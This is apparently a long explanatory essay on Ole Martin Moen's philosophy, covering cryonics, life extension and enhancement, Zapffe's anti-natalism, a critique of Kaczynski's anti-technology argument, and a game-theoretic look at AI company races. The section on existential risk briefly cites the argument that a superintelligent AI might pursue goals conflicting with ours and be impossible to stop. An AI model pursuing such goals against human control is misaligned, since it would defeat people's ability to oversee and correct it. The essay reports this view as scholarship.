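The virtual world also shows how easily the total can change. If each of its years is a tenth as bad as a good year is good, 500,000 of them are worth −50,000. A 1 in 100,000 chance of this lowers the total by 0.5, from +0.3 to −0.2. An enthusiast can point to an equally remote chance of 500,000 blissful years. With outcomes this large, the decision depends on which of two tiny chances is larger, and there is hardly any evidence about that. People who take the trouble to revive a stranger probably mean well more often than not, which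 slightly favours the enthusiast.

In *Cryonics for all?*, Thau (2020) asks whether governments should fund, encourage or even require cryonics. She builds an argument for such policies from a general principle of beneficence, and does not think objections based on cost or population defeat it. She thinks the most serious challenge is that those who revive people might make them suffer. This risk matters more for a government than for an individual buyer, since a compulsory scheme would impose it on people who had not chosen it.

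None of this refutes Moen's second claim, which is only that a small chance *can* be enough. But he cannot treat survival as valuable in itself. Someone buying cryonics, like the patient offered the nauseating medicine, needs some reason to think that the extra time would be pleasant.

Story also objects that nobody can have such a reason. Waking in the distant future would probably be what philosophers call a transformative experience, one that teaches you what something is like and also changes what you want, as having a first child does. Someone living in 400 BCE could not have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them.

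Hedonism removes half of this objection. If only pleasure and pain count, the standard for judging my future stays the same however much I change, whereas if the good were getting what one wants, it would be unclear whether to judge by my present wants or my later ones. The other half remains, since we don't know how much pleasure there would be, and Moen has no special answer to that.

An impartial hedonist, unlike a selfish buyer, must also count other people's feelings. The BMJ piece found cryopreservation largely incompatible with important steps in mourning, because those left behind don't know whether the death is final, and suggests that many of them suffer in silence.

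Cryonics also complicates the debate about assisted dying. In 1990 Thomas Donaldson, who had a brain tumour, sued unsuccessfully for the right to be preserved before it destroyed the parts of his brain he most wanted to keep. Opponents of euthanasia often say that medicine exists to extend life, yet a patient like Donaldson wants to die early in order to live longer. Minerva and Sandberg note that Moen and the bioethicist David Shaw have both pointed out this paradox. Minerva and Sandberg conclude that the usual objections to euthanasia do not apply to such a patient. A fair number of doctors seem open to the idea. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked doctors about patients who had already chosen assisted dying, 44% would allow preservation to begin once the patient was unconscious but before the heart stopped, and 29% were opposed.

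### Longer lives and cleverer people

Reviving an 85-year-old would be of little use without also doing something about old age. Moen counts slowing, stopping or reversing ageing as a typical form of human enhancement, and he has also written about the subject for Norwegian readers. His list of Norwegian publications includes an essay called "The end of the human being as we know it" (2014) and a magazine column about the future called "When age was not just a number" (2021). In 2017 the university newspaper Khrono interviewed him under a headline calling him a philosopher of the future who is fighting old age.

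Moen's hedonism supports cryonics and other ways of extending life only if the extra years are happy. He also distinguishes whether enhancement would be good from whether it will happen. A person can favour an end to ageing while expecting to die at 80, just as one can favour free immigration while thinking no country will ever allow it.

Many people object less to the risks of such projects than to the attitude behind them. In 2018 the Oslo student journal Filosofisk supplement published an issue on nature, with an editorial that raised the question of whether people should use new technology to adjust human nature to their needs. The journal also arranged a debate on humans and nature between Moen and the philosophy professor Arne Johan Vetlesen. Filosofisk supplement's *Natur* (2018) describes the two as starting from very different standpoints.

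Martin Nyberg's article on Theodor Adorno in the same issue reflects Vetlesen's outlook. Vetlesen holds that philosophy grows out of the surrounding culture and helps to reproduce its habits, good and bad. Nyberg draws on him when he complains that philosophers argue at length about whether nature has intrinsic value while nature itself suffers. Nyberg mainly criticizes domination, in which people impose goals on natural things that those things would never have set for themselves. Adorno applied this idea to our inner nature as well as to forests and animals, so the same criticism would seem to apply to redesigning ourselves.

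Moen's theory leaves little room for that complaint. Animals can suffer but rivers and species cannot, so it makes no sense to a hedonist to say that nature as a whole suffers. Likewise, a drug that relieves someone's misery does not dominate anything capable of suffering. Vetlesen's point about culture is harder to dismiss, since a society used to controlling its surroundings may be a poor judge of which parts of human nature need fixing.

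In "Bright New World" (2016), Moen considered raising intelligence, a trait that seems clearly worth improving. Häyry (2016) responded in *Increasing the Sum Total of General Intelligence*, subtitled "What, How, and Why?" Moen published a reply the same year, as well as a newspaper essay called "What kind of children should we make?"

It is not clear what a sum total of intelligence would be. IQ tests rank people against an average that psychologists set at 100, so if everyone became cleverer by the same amount, new tests would still give an average of 100. Adding the scores together is no better, because two people with an IQ of 100 would count as having more intelligence than one person with 150, and the simplest way to raise the total would be to have more children.

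A hedonist especially needs a reason to enhance intelligence, because for hedonists intelligence, like knowledge, has only instrumental value. Moen therefore needs to show that more intelligent people are happier or make others happier. One obvious argument is that they could find cures for painful diseases. But the Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe thought that human intelligence made life unbearable.

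### Zapffe's case against having children

Peter Wessel Zapffe (1899–1990) was an essayist, playwright and mountaineer who held that people should not have children, a view called anti-natalism. Moen's essay on him won the University of Oslo's Zapffe prize in 2019. Moen later summarised part of it in *Norwegian Pessimistic Anti-Natalism* (2022) for the American Philosophical Association's blog.

Zapffe thought evolution had made humans too clever for their own good. Our intellect lets us hunt, cook and plan, but it also makes us aware of our deaths, the suffering of others and our insignificance in the universe. He compared it to a sharp sword without a handle, which cuts the person who wields it. In his 1933 essay "The Last Messiah", a prehistoric hunter goes out with his bow, is overcome by kinship with everything that suffers, and never shoots. Others find him dead beside a waterhole.

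Most of us don't feel like this. Zapffe's explanation was that we suppress disturbing thoughts, attach ourselves to comforting fictions such as home, church and nation, and fill our waking hours with distractions. This makes his view hard to refute, because he can treat anyone's contentment as a sign that the suppression is working. A hedonist should be suspicious of this reasoning, because if contentment is pleasant, it is good while it lasts, whatever sustains it.

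Moen reconstructs the argument against having children as follows:

1. Human lives contain so much suffering and so little happiness that they tend not to be worth living.
2. Only extinction can end human suffering, because its source is human nature and no social reform can remove that.
3. It is immoral to create a life that one cannot reasonably expect to be worth living.
4. Therefore it is immoral to have children.

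Zapffe never stated premise 3, but the argument needs it. Premise 1 sets him apart from David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist today. Benatar also thinks life is bad, but his main argument is that the happiness in a life gives us no reason to create it, whereas the suffering in it gives us a reason not to. Any suffering would therefore count against having a child, however happy the child would be.

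### Does pessimism support enhancement?

Moen rejects Zapffe's conclusion by disputing premise 2. He argues that if the trouble lies in human nature, changing human nature might cure it, and that the worse our present condition is, the more we stand to gain from the change.

He argues that pessimism also answers the usual objections to enhancement. Some critics say medicine should treat the sick and leave the healthy alone, but if Zapffe is right, the ordinary human condition is a kind of sickness. Others see enhancement as a demand for perfection, though a pessimist would be aiming only for a life worth living. The last objection is that such technology might wipe us out. Zapffe already preferred extinction to life as it is, so on his premises we could gain a great deal by trying and would lose nothing.

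The argument favours only some enhancements. If thinking causes our misery, making people cleverer could make it worse, and if life is bad, extending it doesn't help. A pessimist should want technology that directly makes people feel better. According to Moen, Zapffe mentioned biotechnology only twice and thought little of it. He dismissed genetic control of our longing for meaning, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, as a curiosity because the science was so far off. His objection was about feasibility and leaves open whether such control would be good.

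Someone might object that a happiness technology would be another way of hiding from the truth. Moen replies that if suffering is the problem, reducing suffering reduces the problem. This reply works if Zapffe was a hedonist, but Moen grants that Zapffe may have thought meaninglessness bad in itself. In that case, the happier people would still be missing something, like the people in Nozick's experience machine.

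Moen also argues against human extinction in a way that connects the essay to his work on animals. If humans died out, wild animals would go on starving and being eaten, perhaps in greater numbers, and nobody would be left who could help them. A pessimist who cares about all suffering should therefore want to preserve the human intellect and use it to reduce that suffering.

The claim that there is nothing to lose is as doubtful here as it was for cryonics. Besides succeeding or ending in extinction, an attempt to improve human nature could leave people alive but more miserable than before, for instance if it gave them longer lives or sharper minds without making them happier. Moen's preference for enhancing happiness lowers that risk but doesn't remove it.

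Another problem is the people who will be born before technology can make life good. Moen notes that about 140 million children are born each year. At that rate, 14 billion people will be born if the technology takes a century to arrive. On Zapffe's first premise most of those lives will not be worth living, and premise 3 forbids creating them. A pessimist who adds up all happiness and suffering over time might accept this for the sake of a much happier future, but Zapffe's argument applies to each new life separately. Moen's reasoning therefore gives a pessimist good grounds to support the research, and to drop anti-natalism once the technology exists, but it does not show that a pessimist may have children now.

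*From Abstinence to Assistance* (2025) draws a more cautious conclusion from similar considerations. It argues that because people will go on having children whatever anti-natalists say, anti-natalists should support procreative beneficence, the principle that parents should choose, among the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. The paper treats such selection as second best to having no children, so anti-natalists can accept it without giving up their view.

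Moen addresses his argument to pessimists, and its treatment of extinction depends on their pessimism. Someone who thinks that most lives are worth living, and that future ones could be better still, has a lot to lose if a dangerous technology goes wrong. Moen accepts that the risk of extinction can give such a person a good reason for caution.

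## Existential risk, dangerous technology and what Moen has said about AI

Moen says most about dangerous technology in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019), an article about Ted Kaczynski, who used mail bombs to try to stop technological progress. Kaczynski resigned as an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley and went to live alone in a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and wounded 23. In 1995 he threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future". The FBI recommended printing it, and members of his family recognised the style and contacted the police. In prison he wrote a longer defence of his views, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016).

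Moen reconstructs the argument of both works, and then asks how much of it survives if we judge technology by more reasonable ethical standards.

### Kaczynski's argument

Kaczynski never spells out his ethical assumptions, so Moen has to infer the fourth step below from what he wrote:

1. Humans evolved to live in small communities close to nature. Industrial society makes them suffer, because it takes away their control over their lives and the need to struggle for survival.
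2. Nobody can control technological progress.
3. If progress continues, either humanity will die out, perhaps because of intelligent machines, or nearly everyone will live like a domesticated animal, as in *Brave New World*.
4. Both outcomes are so much worse than pre-industrial life that any amount of suffering is worth enduring to avoid them.
5. Therefore people should destroy industrial society, by violence if necessary.

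The first step relies on what Kaczynski called surrogate activities. He thought modern people can survive with so little effort that they invent goals to strive for. He counted most scientific research among these activities, along with the pursuit of wealth beyond what a person needs to live. He believed surrogate activities never truly satisfy anyone, because only a real struggle can.

He gave several reasons for the second step. Control requires prediction, and societies are too complex for their members to predict for long. Groups that restrain themselves also tend to lose to competitors. A group that uses only renewable energy will tend to do worse than one that burns fossil fuels, and it leaves more of the fuel to its rivals. Finally, each new technology solves some pressing problem, so accepting it seems sensible, whatever follows later. Cars were useful at first, but cities then grew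 in ways that made walking difficult, which led more people to buy cars. Few people would refuse a genetic technique that eliminated a hereditary disease, but Kaczynski thought that enough such improvements would turn human beings into engineered products.

In the *Brave New World* outcome, society meets everyone's physical needs, gives them harmless hobbies and treats anyone who becomes dissatisfied. Kaczynski admitted that these people might be happy but objected that they would not be free. Moen does not say in the article whether such a society would be bad. As a hedonist, he could fault it only for pain it caused or pleasure it failed to provide, so on this point he disagrees with Kaczynski more deeply than the article shows.

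### Counting the harms on one side only

Moen accepts that industrialisation has changed human life very quickly and that many of the changes are for the worse. His central objection is that Kaczynski counts the harms technology causes but not the harms it prevents. Global life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late 18th century, thanks to technologies such as sewers, vaccines, antibiotics and artificial fertiliser. Reading glasses, painkillers and pianos have enriched many lives.

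Kaczynski's treatment of disease shows that this is more than an oversight. He concedes that "primitive man" is powerless against illness but can accept the risk stoically. Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not bear their own problems stoically too. Kaczynski's only answer is that disease is part of the nature of things and nobody's fault, whereas technology imposes its harms on people. That difference matters for assigning blame, but Kaczynski is comparing how well people live. The objection resembles Moen's argument that being natural does not make suffering in the wild any less bad.

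Kaczynski applies the same double standard elsewhere. He worries about power plants failing and bureaucracies being oppressive, but not about the rains failing or tribes being oppressive. He grants that the law lets anyone leave and live in the wild, as he did himself, but says this opportunity is worthless because society *gives* it to people. Moen observes that, judged this way, industrial society fails whatever it does.

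Kaczynski could have tried to defend the asymmetry by appealing to freedom. Someone who catches a disease is unlucky, while someone who depends on a large organisation is subject to other people's decisions, which may be a distinct kind of harm. That harm would count against industrial society, but disease would still count against pre-industrial life, and so would domination by a tribe. Kaczynski would still have to explain why freedom outweighs all the deaths that medicine prevents.

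Moen also finds the third step weak. Kaczynski gives no argument that only two futures are possible, and his certainty fits badly with his claim that no society can predict its own behaviour. The two don't contradict each other, since we can sometimes foresee where a process will end without foreseeing its course. A doctor, for example, may know that an untreated disease will be fatal but not how it will develop. Kaczynski doesn't offer the similar evidence he would need about technology.

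Kaczynski's remedy also conflicts with his own account of competition. Unless every country gave up industry together, those that kept it would gain an advantage over the rest. Moen suspects that Kaczynski did not need to believe the revolution would succeed. If nothing in industrial society has real value, fighting it is worthwhile even if the fight will probably fail, like trying to escape from a concentration camp. Moen offers pessimists such as Zapffe a similar but nonviolent argument for enhancement, that they have nothing to lose by trying it.

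### Two problems that remain

Moen thinks Kaczynski is right about two things, even if we count harms and benefits evenhandedly. The first is the *epistemic problem* that we cannot predict the effects of new technology. Moen says nobody could have known that the printing press would trigger the Reformation, that the industrial revolution would lead to Communism, or that splitting the atom would lead to the atomic bomb.

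Physicists saw that a bomb was possible within weeks of learning about nuclear fission in early 1939, so it is a poor example of unforeseen effects. It better illustrates Moen's other concern, a *coordination problem*: even if we could foresee a technology's effects, we might not be able to control it, because any group that holds back loses ground to groups that do not. The physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their fission results secret, but a rival team in Paris published anyway.

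Competition between AI companies, which Moen does not discuss, has the same structure. Suppose that two companies can each hold back a powerful system until they know it is safe, or race to release it. The payoffs here are invented:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A gains one unit by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Better forecasting would not help them, since they already know every outcome. Real companies face both problems, because they also disagree about how dangerous their systems are.

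### Agreement from the other side

Moen finds it striking that some people who share these worries are prominent defenders of human enhancement, whom one would expect to oppose Kaczynski. His early example of someone with these worries is the computer scientist Bill Joy, who is not a prominent defender of enhancement. In his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy warned that genetic engineering and nanotechnology could perhaps eradicate humanity, and that we cannot yet know how people will use them. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but admitted to seeing some merit in his reasoning.

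The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI poses a significant risk of wiping out humanity. Moen emphasises the coordination problem in Bostrom's work, that an arms race might lead people to build and use more powerful AI, including in autonomous weapons, before they know how to handle it. Moen leaves out the book's best-known argument, that a machine far more intelligent than we are might pursue goals that conflict with ours and be impossible to stop, even if its developer had no rivals.

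In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu trace the danger to human psychology. Short-sightedness, aggression and hostility to strangers helped our ancestors, who lived in small tribes and fought with spears and clubs, but the same traits could be catastrophic in people with modern weapons. Moen considers this especially close to Kaczynski's view, since both hold that human nature is poorly suited to rapid technological progress. Unlike Kaczynski, who wanted to get rid of the technology, Persson and Savulescu want to improve people.

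Bostrom and Savulescu also think that technology could bring about a very good future, with longer and more enjoyable lives and less violence and disease. So they have much more to lose than Kaczynski from abandoning it. According to Moen, both recommend heavy investment in research on existential risk, stronger institutions, and more international cooperation so that governments can regulate new technologies effectively. Savulescu also defends more surveillance and *moral enhancement*, which means using social and perhaps biological means to make people more cooperative, impartial, rational and empathetic.

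Moen briefly endorses recommendations along these lines. He writes that they "seem far more promising" than Kaczynski's for anyone who worries about technology and wants a good future for humanity, but that it is difficult to estimate how feasible they are. He does not rank them or defend them one by one, and he neither singles out surveillance for approval nor objects to it.

In the two-company example, if a regulator fined each company 1.5 units for racing, a company that raced alone would get 2.5 instead of 4, and holding back would become the better choice whatever the other did. But the regulator would have to catch more than two thirds of offenders, which is one reason to want surveillance. The fine would also have to apply to both companies. If only A's government imposed it, A would hold back and get 1 while B raced ahead and got 4. National institutions are therefore not enough without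 international cooperation.

Moral enhancement would work by changing what people care about. Suppose the people running each company came to value the other company's gains at 60% of their own. If the other company held back, holding back would be worth 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 to them, and racing 4 + 0.6 = 4.6. If the other company raced, holding back would be worth 3.4 and racing 3.2. They would do better by holding back in both cases, so neither company would need a regulator to restrain it.

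But it would be hard to get that far. If only one side became more considerate, it would hold back while its rival raced, as it would under a law that bound only one country. Biological moral enhancement would also be a new technology, so the epistemic problem applies to it too. And the people who would have to adopt it are the short-sighted people Persson and Savulescu describe. Moen doesn't discuss these difficulties, although they support his caution about feasibility.

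Kaczynski touched on a similar idea when he wrote that humans would probably die out unless someone engineered them, biologically or psychologically, to fit their new way of life. Moen presumes that Kaczynski rejected this solution because he thought a life altered by technology could hardly be a good one, not because he thought it impossible to engineer humans in this way.

### Can philosophy discourage terrorists?

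Moen ends the article by proposing that academic philosophers reconstruct the views of dangerous ideologues, separate the factual premises from the ethical ones, and explain exactly where the reasoning goes wrong. He expects philosophy to play only a modest part in fighting terrorism. But he believes such criticism can in many cases discourage ideological violence more effectively than condemnation and threats, insofar as the violence really is ideological.

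Moen gives no evidence for this comparison, and says that hardly anyone has tried the method. It probably has little chance of working on a committed terrorist. Moen challenges Kaczynski's admirers to defend their unusual values or to reach the same conclusions without them. But someone who sincerely believes that only a life of natural struggle is worth living can treat that belief as a starting point that needs no defence. Moen accepts a similar limit in his own case for hedonism.

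Readers who are attracted to Kaczynski's ideas but have not acted on them are a more realistic audience, and Moen says he hopes to dissuade some of them. The reactions of Joy and the philosopher David Skrbina suggest that people can take the warnings seriously and still reject the violence. According to Moen, Skrbina was the only academic philosopher to have discussed Kaczynski in any detail before him. Skrbina exchanged letters with Kaczynski for years and called him "a revolutionary for our time", but does not endorse his calls for violence. Moen is therefore right to concentrate on the ethical step from the warnings to the killing, although Joy and Skrbina were never likely to kill anyone, so their reactions are weak evidence about people who might.

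The method also depends on identifying the right mistake. *A critique of Theodore Kaczynski from an excentric point of view* (2019), a thesis that draws on the philosopher Helmuth Plessner, instead attributes most of Kaczynski's anxieties to tensions inherent in human existence, and his violence to blind faith in an anti-technological utopia. If that is correct, a critic should attack the hope of a better life after industry. On Moen's reading, this would achieve little, because Kaczynski could justify the struggle without expecting it to succeed.

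The philosopher John Danaher, interviewing Moen in *Episode #51* of his podcast, raises the concern that a philosopher who engages with a terrorist's ideas may make them look respectable. In the article, Moen admits that nobody should want violence to become an effective way of spreading ideas. He replies that Kaczynski's views are already widely known, partly through a 2017 television series, and that the worst situation is one in which ideas are famous but nobody criticises them carefully. That is a good reason to discuss Kaczynski, but it does not apply to extremists few people have heard of.

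### The rest of the record on AI

In the article, Moen makes one claim about AI entirely in his own voice. He writes that the continuing development of biological weapons, nanoweapons and "AI weapons" increases the threat from terrorists, including the existential threat. This claim is about people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. Moen also reports Bostrom's fear of eradication and treats it as a worry that deserves attention, but he gives no probability for it. He does not say when very powerful AI might arrive or how anyone could make it safe.

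Moen has published no scholarly work devoted to AI, judging by the titles of the 30 scientific publications on OsloMet's list, which runs to 2026. His profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists none either, though it omits some of his known papers.

He has discussed the subject in public. In 2023 Moen took part in a panel called "Chatbots, artificial intelligence, literature and art: where will this end?" with the AI researcher Morten Goodwin and two others, according to OsloMet. In 2025 he joined Vetlesen, his opponent in the 2018 debate on humans and nature, and Hannah Winther for a panel on "Intelligence and human dignity" at the På Kanten festival. OsloMet's list gives only the titles of these events, and the second title does not mention AI. The show notes for *Episode #51* list a segment of about five minutes comparing Kaczynski with Bostrom, Persson and Savulescu,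 but do not summarise what Moen said.

Some of Moen's Norwegian journalism may also be relevant. In 2022 the weekly newspaper Morgenbladet published "What should we be most afraid of right now?", a piece by Moen and two other contributors. The bibliography on Moen's website also lists the 2014 essay on the end of the human being as we know it, nine columns about the future from 2020 to 2022, and a 2019 interview headed "The philosopher wants to stop terrorists". None of these titles mentions AI, and online searches did not turn up the text of the essay or the interview. The titles alone do not show whether Moen discussed AI in these pieces or what he thought of it.
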